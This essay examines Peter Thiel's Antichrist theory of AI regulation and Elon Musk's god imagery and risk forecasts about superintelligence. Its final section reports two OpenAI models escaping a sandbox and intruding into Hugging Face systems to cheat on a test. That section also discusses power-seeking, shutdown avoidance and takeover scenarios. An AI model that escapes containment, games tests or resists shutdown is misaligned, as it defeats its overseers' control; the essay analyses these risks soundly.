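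Most of the essay is about violence. Thiel argued that Western politics since John Locke had set aside questions about religion and human nature, because people used to kill one another over them, and had focused on commerce instead. Osama bin Laden, the heir to a fortune, did not fit a theory in which people mainly want to be richer. Thiel then turned for guidance to three thinkers who had taken human violence more seriously.

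Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, held that politics consists of telling friends from enemies. He thought a united world would have no enemies and therefore no politics, and he regarded its peace as false and sinister. He also revived the idea of the katechon, which he saw in the medieval Christian empire. Thiel shares his suspicion of world unity, but in 2007 he thought fighting enemies in Schmitt's spirit could end in nuclear war.

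The essay's title refers to Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who thought decent states must sometimes act outside their own laws. In the passage on Strauss, Thiel suggested that secret cooperation between intelligence services would be a better path to a global American peace than the debates of the United Nations. This is hard to reconcile with his later fear of a state that monitors every keystroke. He could answer that America's spies would not be a world government, but he now thinks America itself could become one.

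Thiel's greatest influence was his mentor René Girard, a French scholar who taught at Stanford. Girard thought people learn what to want by copying one another, and so become rivals for the same things. The rivalry spreads until a community unites against a single victim, a scapegoat, whose death or expulsion restores calm. He thought the Gospels exposed this mechanism by showing that the victim was innocent. People who understand that can no longer make peace so easily by blaming someone, and they now have nuclear weapons.

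Thiel draws two lessons from Girard. He distrusts unanimous crowds, and a world state would be "the largest crowd" possible. He also expects the Antichrist to look like an improved version of Christ, a humanitarian and philanthropist who takes up the cause of victims. He told Robinson that it is good to behave like the Good Samaritan, but that a government that forces everyone to do so has turned the parable into its opposite. First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* connects Girard to Thiel's fear of an "unjust peace", and argues that societies without a religious outlet for envy turn to control and surveillance.

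Thiel's picture of the Antichrist comes mainly from the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, who published a short tale about him in 1900. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts the plot in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*. The Antichrist is a gifted pacifist who wins the world's gratitude and then its obedience, and calls a council of the churches. He offers the Catholics a restored papacy, the Orthodox a center of learning and the Protestants an institute for studying the Bible. Most of them accept. Then an old monk asks the Antichrist what he personally believes about Christ, and he can't answer.

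Thiel thinks Solovyov's tale and *Lord of the World*, a 1907 novel by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, share a plot hole, because neither explains why people would submit to the Antichrist. His solution is that the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon, which nobody could have done convincingly in 1900, before weapons that could cause it existed. The central idea of Thiel's theory, that a tyrant would rise through fear of technology, is therefore his own addition to Solovyov's story.

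Readers disagree about how much Schmitt, Strauss and Girard explain Thiel's views. According to Bullard's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, the theories of Schmitt that Thiel heard from an Austrian theologian thirty years ago have guided him ever since. Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* is unconvinced by critics who claim that Girard's thought caused Thiel's right-wing politics. John Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, reads Thiel's 2007 essay as a kind of negotiation in which Schmitt and Strauss stand for two violent futures, making Girard look like the moderate compromise. Thiel did end that essay by advising a Christian statesman to side with peace in every close case. His 2009 case for exit mentions none of the three, and a reader could accept it without having heard of them.

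### How the argument acquired named opponents

In the Hoover interviews, Thiel mostly described the Antichrist as a pattern that could take the form of a person, an ideology such as communism, or a system of government. He considered rulers such as Nero and Napoleon partial examples. He didn't accuse anyone alive, apart from a joke about Bernie Sanders, who is a senator from Vermont like Benson's villain. His theory became more specific as he repeated it.

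The change was clear by June 2025, when Thiel told Douthat that the Antichrist of earlier centuries might have been a mad scientist, but that Greta Thunberg was a more likely model today. In San Francisco that autumn, he called the modern Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to recordings Reason acquired. He said that Thunberg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the Antichrist's "legionnaires", argue for world government to stop science. This describes Yudkowsky's position on AI fairly well, although he wants to stop one technology, not all science. Thunberg campaigns for governments to cut emissions, which is very different from asking for a world government, so the description fits her badly.

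Thiel put the theory into print with "Voyages to the End of the World", the first of two essays he wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things. It looks for the Antichrist in literature, including Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a seventeenth-century story about an island run by scientists. In a passage quoted by the Turkish news site Harici, Thiel and Wolfe write that Joabin, a wise man who explains the island to visitors, "is the biblical Antichrist". Bacon never says this, so the reading depends on hidden clues, and a reader who is looking for an Antichrist can find such clues in many books.

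Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. The Rome talks ran from Sunday to Wednesday at an undisclosed venue and were closed to the press, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). The pontifical university where Pope Leo XIV wrote his doctoral thesis denied hosting them. The Catholic University of America said it was not a sponsor, although an independent institute housed there helped organize them.

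The second First Things essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", appeared that July. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) printed a long extract. In it, Thiel argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living at the end of time but spoke of it openly only in old age. Thiel thinks Benedict suspected that the Antichrist was Hans Küng, a former colleague and liberal Swiss theologian who promoted a shared ethic for all religions as a path to world peace and died in 2021. The National Catholic Reporter wrote that the essay also presented Pope Francis as a potential Antichrist figure. In the extract, Thiel calls the theory that Benedict suspected Francis tempting, but rejects it in favor of Küng.

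By the autumn, Thiel was targeting living, influential people. In Nashville he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo of using AI's unpopularity to gain popularity. He said Obama knew that the Democrats "have no ideas, but they can at least oppose AI," but Tuddenham notes that Obama had urged the party to develop a plan for AI policy. Thiel also said Leo needed a popular cause to distract from the Church's sexual abuse scandals. He offered no evidence for either motive in the remarks that Politico reported.

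These accusations don't fit the original theory well, because it describes sincere people who unwittingly help to build a tyranny, and Thiel portrays Obama and Leo as opportunists. If AI is as "politically unpopular" as Thiel says, a politician who promises to limit it is offering voters something they want, so Thiel is once again objecting to what majorities choose.

There is good evidence for what Thiel said in Nashville, despite his precautions. Guards made people hand over notebooks, pens and Bibles on the first night, according to Smiley. But Motycka, in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*, reported that the Nashville Scene had several full transcripts and recordings less than an hour after the talk ended. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), a hostile piece, gives the fullest account of the third lecture. It describes Thiel arguing that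 the atomic bomb turned public enthusiasm for science into fear, and that the officials who managed this fear halted progress. Thiel finished the four lectures without saying who the Antichrist is, a complaint made in the headline of Motycka's later report.

### What he says about AI itself

Thiel says little about how AI might go wrong. He lists AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics, and told Robinson that people must find a way to discuss technologies that are dangerous but where "it's even more dangerous not to do them." He doesn't explain how an AI might escape human control or what its builders should do to prevent that.

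Thiel also expects less from AI than many of the people building it do. In the Douthat interview he compared it roughly to the internet in the late 1990s, a large change but not a total transformation of society. He still wanted it to go ahead, because he saw so little progress anywhere else. This estimate makes the first step of his argument harder to support, since a technology on the scale of the internet would not end civilization. Thiel can reply that people only have to believe it might, because even unfounded fear creates demand for a protector. But then his case against regulation depends on the fear being exaggerated, and he would need to show that the experts who expect far more from AI are wrong.

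Critics also point to Thiel's hesitation of several seconds in that interview when Douthat asked whether he wanted the human race to endure. A host of the podcast Straight White American Jesus remarked that Thiel seemed more at ease discussing Armageddon. Thiel went on to say yes, and the pause is poor evidence of what he wants, particularly since he had begun to explain that he also wanted humans to transform themselves.

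His clearest practical argument is about China. On June 30, 2026, at the Aspen Ideas Festival, he responded to *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that Pope Leo had issued in May. Walters (2026) reported for CNN in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that Thiel accused the pope of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent." The audience laughed, but the accusation rested on the argument that American leaders might follow the encyclical and Chinese leaders would not, so it could slow only the United States in the AI race.

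Thiel repeated the point on a recorded podcast in Berlin that September. "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope," he said. He added that Leo was not an agent of the Communists but "at least acting as a useful idiot", and admitted that this might be too harsh. Hale (2026) recounts the exchange in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* and complains that Thiel never disputed a single sentence of the encyclical. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, told the National Catholic Reporter that the Aspen remarks reflected a wartime mentality in which "whoever is not working with us is working for the enemy."

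Thiel is right that a limit binding only American companies could help their Chinese competitors, though how much depends on the limit. A company can publish a required safety plan in very little time, but it might lose its lead under a long ban on training new models.

The China argument also creates a problem for the rest of Thiel's theory. If China will not accept outside limits on AI, no world authority can form by agreement, and a safety treaty is unlikely to produce the tyranny he fears. If China would accept limits, they need not favor it. Thiel might answer that a one-sided slowdown would let China win the race and impose a world state by force. That fear is coherent, but it is a fear of conquest by a dictatorship, and advocates of AI safety rules would have contributed to that conquest only by slowing their own side.

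Together, the two arguments leave very few limits on AI that Thiel could accept. He objects to national limits because rivals will ignore them, and to global limits because they need a global enforcer.

### From a California law to a world authority

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, shows how far an actual law is from the authority Thiel describes. It requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. Like New York's act, it does not make a company ask permission before training a model. For SB 53 to lead to a world authority, at least six more things would have to happen:

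1. Legislators would have to replace disclosure with permission, so that an official could stop a company from training or releasing a model.
2. Congress, or most other states, would have to adopt the stricter rule.
3. Other governments, including China's, would have to agree to the same limits.
4. They would have to let an international body inspect data centers and punish violators, instead of enforcing the limits themselves.
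5. The body would have to extend its power from a few AI developers to ordinary people's computers, speech or money.
6. Countries would have to lose the ability to leave or to refuse its orders.

Some of this is already plausible. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and legislators do tighten rules over time. SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they take international standards into account, a small move toward the harmonized rules that worry Thiel. The later steps are much harder, because governments rarely give international bodies the power to punish them and usually keep the option to withdraw, as the United States has done twice with the Paris climate agreement.

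The fifth step depends partly on engineering. Training a frontier model currently takes an enormous data center, which inspectors can find without reading anyone's email. If training becomes cheap enough for a small group to do on ordinary equipment, checking a few large sites will no longer be enough, and Thiel's remark about keystrokes will become more realistic. People who want global limits on AI should say what they would do in that case.

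If each of the six steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six happening would be about 1.6%. At 80% for each step, it would be about 26%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. But anyone who thinks SB 53 will probably end in tyranny has to believe that nearly every step is very likely once the previous one has happened, and the third and fourth steps are not very likely.

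Thiel's best answer is that a frightening disaster could make governments take several of the steps within a few months instead of one at a time. Reason's writer compares his warning to *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book in which the historian Robert Higgs argued that governments grow during emergencies and never fully shrink back. The September 11 attacks led to something like this in the United States, and Thiel defended part of it. It would also be worth a good deal of effort to avoid even a 1.6% chance of permanent tyranny.

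But if a world authority would arise from disasters, a law that helps officials notice problems early makes that authority less likely. An incident report that prevents a catastrophe also prevents the panic that would follow. On Thiel's own theory, a modest disclosure law could be one of the forces that hold back the Antichrist.

### Objections from theologians

Many of Thiel's religious critics think he is using prophecy to protect political and commercial interests. One of them, the Jesuit priest Antonio Spadaro, calls the apocalypse a strategy in *Peter Thiel in Rome* (2026), an essay on the Rome lectures. He says that any analysis must begin with Thiel's move "from capital to sacred text." The suspicion is reasonable, but Thiel has spent years on an argument that brings him plenty of ridicule, and a lobbyist who only wanted weaker regulation would be unlikely to do that.

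Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised Popes Francis and Leo, objected to what Thiel's ideas would do to ordinary politics. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* presents Benanti's response as a rejection by the Vatican. In the extract that Il Foglio published, Thiel complains that a priest who had not attended the lectures publicly wondered whether to burn him for heresy, then notes that the heresy was political, against the liberal consensus. Thiel seems to have enjoyed the charge. For years he has called the questions that interest him taboo, so accusing him of dissent from liberal opinion does little to refute him.

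An article in Avvenire, a newspaper owned by Italy's bishops, said that "Peter Thiel does not believe humanity can be redeemed" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It claimed that he favors replacing democracy with an elite "superplutocracy" that would watch over humanity and keep the Antichrist away. Thiel's published statements don't support the claim about an elite that monitors everyone, since he says he fears global monitoring. He also told Robinson that history is not predetermined and that people can still choose a third way. Avvenire's claim that his Antichrist could be "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress" is better supported.

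A person who believes that some force, the katechon, must hold back the end of the world can excuse almost anything that force does. Schmitt, for example, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents in 1934. Wolfgang Palaver, the Austrian theologian who discussed Schmitt with Thiel in the 1990s, criticizes Schmitt and advocates nonviolence. Thiel knows the danger, and says that America is a natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. Yet in San Francisco he praised the Cold War CIA as a "rogue thing", and said that anti-communists could do "some pretty bad stuff" because the communists were so much worse. He told Robinson that he has "a preference for the Christianity of Constantine", the Roman emperor who joined the faith to state power. Thiel applies his warning about absolute power much more readily to his opponents' governments than to his own side's.

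Thiel also uses scripture loosely. He treats "peace and safety" as the Antichrist's slogan, citing Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In that verse, people in general say the words as sudden destruction arrives. Paul is warning complacent people, and he doesn't mention a ruler who wins power by frightening them. Thiel also cites a verse in Matthew about wars and rumors of wars, in which Jesus tells his followers not to be alarmed. Neither passage rules out Thiel's theory, but a reader would not get it from them.

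Benedict XVI is an especially awkward ally for Thiel. In his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* he called for "a true world political authority" to manage the global economy, disarmament and migration. He wanted it to be bound by law and to follow subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions should be left to the smallest unit able to make them. Thiel told Robinson that subsidiarity would fail in practice, because nobody would let the city of Palo Alto decide about nuclear weapons. He may be right, but then he disagrees with Benedict on the main political question, and it isn't enough to say that the pope whispered his real opinions elsewhere.

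Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas* is milder than Thiel's label of "anti-AI encyclical" suggests. Common Dreams reports that the 42,000-word text calls for strict regulation and warns of a "risk of dehumanization". Hale, who admires Leo, says the encyclical asks governments for binding limits, above all on AI in war. In a Lawfare podcast he called it a middle road, because it treats AI as inevitable and asks for guardrails and attention to people's jobs. Binding limits on weapons would need agreement between rival powers, so Thiel can reasonably ask how anyone would enforce them, but calling for such limits does not amount to calling for a world state.

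Daniel Rober, a Catholic scholar, told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel's ideas now come across as "scapegoating of the left" that clears the way for right-wing authoritarians. That would be a serious lapse for Girard's most famous student, because Girard taught that crowds unite by blaming innocent people. Lichtenberg points out in Thiel's defense that Thiel's legionnaires are naive rather than wicked. But Thiel named them as the servants of ultimate evil in front of sold-out audiences, who may not remember the qualification.

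### Secular objections and defenses

Lichtenberg's own objection is that the theory prevents debate. If the people who want to regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can have an ordinary argument about whether a particular rule is well designed. Thiel says he wants more argument, and told Robinson that the first step is to "think about these things really hard." But his method works against that aim, because he rarely discusses what a specific AI law contains. Doing so might force him to admit that some rules carry little risk of tyranny.

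Other critics say Thiel's Antichrist stands for whoever threatens his business. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* calls his targets decoys for commercial rivals. David Gibson of Fordham University told the National Catholic Reporter that the comparison of Leo to a Chinese agent revealed Thiel's attitude to anyone who tries to restrain him at all. Douthat asked Thiel whether an Antichrist might use the surveillance tools that Palantir builds. Thiel answered only that he didn't think he was doing that.

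Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost twenty-five years, asks people to judge the idea by Thiel's record. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he admits that the subject sounds wacky but tells readers to "consider the source", a man who backed Facebook and Trump before others in Silicon Valley would. That record is a fair reason to hear Thiel out, but it is weak evidence that this particular warning about world tyranny is right, because a venture investor can be wrong most of the time and still grow rich from a few enormous successes.

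Reason's writer defended the lectures on libertarian grounds, reading them as a warning about state power, and noted that Thiel also opposes Catholic conservatives who want the state to enforce religious duties. Thiel had even hoped for more conflict between Vice President JD Vance and the pope, because he fears any fusion of church and state. The writer was less comfortable with Thiel's contempt for "lame libertarian abstractions" and his admiration for the old CIA.

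Thiel's best evidence that global control can grow without a world government comes from finance. In his third San Francisco lecture, he described an "Antichrist-like system" made up of "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture." Banks send payment instructions through a single network, SWIFT, and American citizens owe tax to Washington wherever they live. In Nashville, he held out a handful of cash and argued that people are free only if they can give money to anyone for any reason. It has become very hard to move money out of governments' sight, even though no electorate voted for a world financial authority.

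The example doesn't quite support his conclusion. The United States Treasury, which does much of the enforcing, answers to a president and Congress whom Americans can vote out. Large countries outside the system, including Russia and China, have built ways around parts of it. So a powerful state can impose rules far beyond its borders without eliminating its rivals, and its voters still have some control over it. People in other countries have much less control, which is a good reason to worry about American power over AI as well.

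Thiel has suggested one way for countries to cooperate without ending up with a world state. He told Robinson that trade treaties are sometimes worth having, but that people who don't believe in free trade should negotiate them, because they will read the details and hold out for better terms. Skeptics could negotiate an AI agreement in the same way. It might cover only the largest data centers, expire unless governments renewed it, and let any country leave after giving notice. These terms would make a tyranny much less likely, but they would also let a government withdraw and build a dangerous system. Thiel has not said how much of that risk he would accept.

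## Musk's picture of superhuman AI as a god

Musk applies religious language to AI itself, while Thiel applies it to the people and governments that might restrict AI. Since 2014 Musk has compared superintelligence to a demon, a god and an immortal dictator. He uses these images to argue that people will not keep control of something far smarter than they are. He first used them as warnings, years before he had his own AI company. His attitude toward superintelligence has since changed much more than the images have.

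### From the demon to the immortal dictator

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further role. That October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI probably the biggest threat to human existence and said that "we are summoning the demon." He compared AI's developers to the man in horror stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon, and added that it doesn't work out. Afifi-Sabet (2026) featured the line as TechRadar's quote of the day in July 2026, in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, and remarked that many people in the field liken AI to a higher power.

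Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, took the comparison literally. He founded a church called Way of the Future, whose stated purpose was to develop and worship a "Godhead" based on AI. In October 2017 Musk tweeted that Levandowski was on the list of people who "should absolutely *not* be allowed to develop digital superintelligence." Musk gave no reason. He may have objected to the worship, but Levandowski was also at the center of a lawsuit over trade secrets that Google's car company said he had stolen, so Musk could equally have been objecting to his character.

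Musk himself used the word "godlike" in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary released in April 2018. He said that if one company or a small group developed "godlike digital superintelligence", they could take over the world. Unlike a human dictator, he said, an AI would never die, so people would live under "an immortal dictator" they could never escape. This is close to the inescapable tyranny that Thiel fears, but Musk expected it to come from an unrestrained AI laboratory, while Thiel expects it to come from efforts to impose restraints.

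### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk's best-known story about an AI god is about Google co-founder Larry Page. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that the two had been close friends and used to talk about AI late into the night at Page's house in Palo Alto. Musk thought Page did not take the dangers seriously and wanted a superintelligence, "basically a digital god", as soon as possible. When Musk asked what would happen to humanity, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favors his own species, and Musk accepted the label. He has often given this disagreement as one of his reasons for helping to start OpenAI.

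Most of the details come from Musk, and Page rarely speaks in public. But the physicist Max Tegmark described such an argument in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, well before Musk had a competing company to promote. In Tegmark's account, Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, expected it to turn out well if people didn't try to stop or enslave it, and accused Musk of speciesism. Tegmark isn't a neutral witness, since Musk had given $10 million to the institute Tegmark helps run. Still, the quarrel very likely happened in roughly this form.

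Musk and Page disagreed about a question of fact, whether a superintelligence would endanger people, and a question of value, whether it would matter if intelligent machines replaced them. On the second question, Page's reported answer resembles the one some effective accelerationists now give about machine successors. Musk answered that human consciousness is worth protecting because it is ours, and he has kept to that view.

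In April 2023 Musk used "digital god" to describe another man's reckless ambition, but by November it was his own product forecast. At a New York Times conference that month, four months after Musk had announced xAI, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him about the copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Musk joked that by the time the courts decided them "we'll have digital god", and that people could ask it. His use of "boot loader" changed in the same way. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not one, and in April 2025 he posted that "it increasingly appears" that they are, without expressing hope either way.

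### What he said in 2026

Musk gave his fullest recent account of superhuman AI in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, recorded on July 20, 2026, and released three days later. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he thinks AI may exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in roughly five years, and will then do everything better than humans "apart from being human perhaps." He expects "an age of amazing abundance" by 2036. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, AI can still take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, but he has decided to be optimistic.

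Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" two days after the recording. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, took this as a possible reference to the point where AI passes human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast to predict or control. The word also has religious overtones, since critics have long mocked the singularity as a rapture for programmers.

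Musk made the prediction about worship on December 1, 2026, in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast on faith and technology from the Jewish magazine Tablet. The host, Liel Leibovitz, asked whether people who use AI are being idolatrous. INFOVATICANA's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports his answers in Spanish, quoted here in translation back into English. Musk said that if we aren't idolatrous now, "we probably will be", and that "inevitably, someone is going to worship AI or superintelligence." He said that people worship practically anything, and that a superintelligence will seem more or less divine. He also told an old joke in which researchers keep asking a smarter and smarter AI whether God exists, until it answers that now he does.

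In the same conversation, Musk reversed the image. Tesla is building its robot, Optimus, in the shape of a person, and he said, "So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods." IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) led with that line. A god in this sense is a maker, and a maker can lose control of what it makes. Humans could be gods to Optimus in this sense while AI becomes godlike toward humans in every other.

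### Four meanings of "god"

Some of the confusion about what Musk believes comes from the word "god", which can mean a being with vast power, one with vast knowledge, something people worship, or a moral authority that people ought to obey. A superintelligence could have any of the first three without the fourth, like the demon Musk compared AI to in 2014.

Musk is very confident that AI will have vast power. He used to treat that power mainly as a threat, and in 2018 he wanted to prevent any one group from having it. He now tells The Economist that AI will eventually control almost everything, and he told Minton Beddoes that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it." He accepts this power and possibly endorses it, though he says he is accepting the abundance he expects it to bring.

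He also predicts superhuman knowledge, and he welcomes it more openly. xAI's declared purpose is to understand the universe. However, Musk's forecast requires only that AI know and reason better than people do, whereas a god in most religions knows everything. Such a system could still be wrong, so beating every human expert would be no reason to treat its answers as revelation.

Musk predicts worship of AI without recommending it. The prediction is very safe, because it requires only that "someone" worship AI, and Levandowski had founded his church years before. In a milder case, Avi Schiffmann, who sells an AI companion that people wear as a pendant, compared the relationship to one with God in a clip included in the Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"*. INFOVATICANA's Catholic writer complains that Musk describes idolatry as if it were a technical, almost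 statistical risk. This describes Musk's view fairly, since he expects worship as a fact about human beings and didn't tell Leibovitz whether anyone should try to prevent it.

Musk's position is least clear on moral authority. He has never said that people ought to obey a superintelligence because it would be good, and his defense of humanity against Page suggests that he would refuse to. Giatti reports in *Were humans created in God's image?* that when Leibovitz asked why human consciousness should count for more than a really advanced AI, Musk said there was a "good chance" that humans were created in God's image. But he supported this by praising the human hand, which explains why Tesla copies it but not why a person matters more than a machine.

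His idea of God also has little moral content. He told Leibovitz that one could call whatever created the universe God, "I suppose", but that he sees no obvious connection between how people behave and what happens to them, since innocent children die in wars and bad people prosper. Musk's God is mostly a powerful maker, so when he calls AI godlike he is claiming much less about its goodness than a Christian would be, and less than religious readers are likely to assume.

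Other people may grant AI the moral authority anyway. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in October 2026 against treating AI as a religious authority, after Grok had called Jesus the Son of God at a user's request. Altman and Musk are bitter competitors, but the warning is sound. Millions of people already ask chatbots how to live, and a company that can adjust a chatbot's answers can change the advice they get.

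### His forecasts and his odds

Musk's dates have mostly been too early. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than humans by the following year (Morris 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). That October, at an investment summit in Riyadh, he said AI would be able to do anything a human can do within one or two years, and what all humans combined can do probably three years after that, which implied 2028 or 2029. In July 2026 he expected AI to pass the sum of human intelligence in about 2031, so the predicted date had slipped by roughly as much time as had passed.

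Musk has been right about the direction of AI, more so than many people who laughed at him in 2014. Someone planning for the 2030s should take the possibility of superintelligence seriously and treat his date as uncertain by several years in either direction.

His estimates of catastrophe are harder to compare because he keeps describing different events. In November 2017 Rolling Stone quoted him giving humanity only a 5 to 10% chance of making AI safe. By the Riyadh summit he thought AI was "most likely going to be great", with a 10 to 20% chance "that it goes bad", according to Fortune (2024). In early 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was about 20%. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz said on television that Musk had told him AI had a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).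 A person could consistently give each of these events a different probability, but the 2017 estimate implies a 90 to 95% chance of failing to make AI safe, and the fall from that figure is too large to be only a matter of wording.

His estimate has barely changed since then, but he has become reluctant to state it. In July, Minton Beddoes asked him whether he still believed in a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots would end humanity. He had already told her that the risk was "not zero". This time he answered that in the long run we are all dead, that physics predicts a universe of thin gray soup, and that "it really is all about the journey, because the destination is terrible." According to a summary on the website that hosts the transcript, he stood by 10 to 20%, but his answer doesn't show whether he did.

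Two months later he was specific again on Chinese state television, putting the chance of a prosperous future at 90% and the risk of being "replaced" at 10%, according to the interview text in 陈's *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！* (2026). He said this risk was a reason to take AI safety very seriously. In December he again described the chance of a superintelligence killing all or nearly all humans as "not zero", according to 新浪网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

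Fortune (2026) reported that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind is wary of putting an exact percentage on the chance of AI causing humanity's downfall, and is just as doubtful of Musk's forecast of abundance. She is right to be wary of precision, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Estimates of 10% and 20% therefore both mean something like "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore", and on that reading Musk has held about the same view since 2024.

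Musk's mood has changed much more than his estimates of the risk. Asked about the danger of AI at a technology summit in Los Angeles in September 2026, he joked that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. Hetzner's *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (2025) reports that he said in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good, and that he wanted to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. These are poor arguments. The heat death of the universe is extremely distant, and the fact that everyone dies someday is no reason to accept a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies together.

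### The chimpanzee argument

Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. "I think it is unlikely," he said. He evidently meant that humans were unlikely to be in control, because he then said that the gap between AI and humans will be vastly greater than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge."

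Musk forecasts that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He also makes a claim about the size of the gap, and argues from the general principle that the much less intelligent do not control the much more intelligent. If all three are true, people will not stay in control.

Musk's forecast about the total intelligence of AI does not establish that any machine will surpass people as people surpass chimpanzees. Adding more minds does not necessarily produce better thinking, as a million chimpanzees together could not design a bridge. If a company ran ten billion copies of a system about as clever as a good engineer, their total thinking could exceed that of eight billion people. Musk's forecast would then come true, though no single copy would be as far above a person as a person is above a chimpanzee. Ten billion fast, tireless engineers who cooperated well might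 be just as hard to control, but because of their number, speed and cooperation rather than superior intelligence.

Musk has used primates to make the point since at least 2018, when he told Axios that humans, once they became much smarter, had pushed the other primates "into a very small habitat." His 2026 version leaves out what happened to the chimpanzees. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also complained that people worried more about insults than about whether AI would destroy humanity.

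### Whether greater intelligence brings control

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, supports the principle. He has said that he knows very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and that the best example is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution gave mothers a strong inclination to respond to their babies, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to give an AI a comparable inclination toward people.

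An AI could threaten people without hating them, because whatever its goal, it will usually achieve more of it if it stays switched on, gathers resources and stops people from changing the goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a mathematical version of this idea. In a broad class of simplified environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. The theorem applies to perfect planners, which trained AI systems are not. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the reasoning to real companies in an interview with Rodriguez. He expects competitors to build economies run by superintelligence because whoever does it first gains huge military and economic advantages, and the AI then to take over because it can pursue its goals better without humans.

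There is some evidence that AI systems break out of their limits to complete ordinary tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a test environment with no direct access to the internet, and had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's report, they did it to cheat on an internal test. They showed no sign of trying to rule anyone, and people found out and stopped them. But they treated a security barrier as an obstacle to the task, as the theory predicts, and a more capable system would be harder to catch.

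People could also give control away. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even without a machine rebellion, companies, armies and governments could hand AI one decision after another, because those that refuse fall behind, until human wishes hardly affect what happens. In October 2026 Musk raised a related danger in a post on X about super-persuasive AI. A system that could talk people into almost anything would rarely have to use force. His prediction about worship matters here because people who regard a machine as divine are unlikely to switch it off.

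The most obvious reply is that chimpanzees did not make humans. AI developers, unlike chimpanzees, can to some extent choose their creation's training, test it in isolation, read its thoughts and keep a copy of an earlier version in case the new one misbehaves. The reply is a good one, but it depends on these methods working, and the Hugging Face intrusion began inside an isolated test.

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans want status and power because evolution shaped us as social animals that competed for them, and that a machine need not inherit this desire, however intelligent it is. They are right that being clever does not make anyone want to rule, and plenty of brilliant people work for less brilliant ones. Their argument answers the fear of an AI that wants power for its own sake, like a movie villain. It does much less against Turner's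 point, because an AI could seek power as a means to some dull objective.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is probably the best case against Musk's inference. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A system has power only if people connect it to bank accounts, laboratories, weapons or other machines, and people can limit those connections, monitor them and keep the right to overrule the system. Boards already supervise experts whose work they could not do. On this view, whether humans stay in charge depends on millions of decisions about deployment, most of which haven't been made yet. The argument is weakest on competition, since a company or an army that keeps every human check may lose to one that doesn't.

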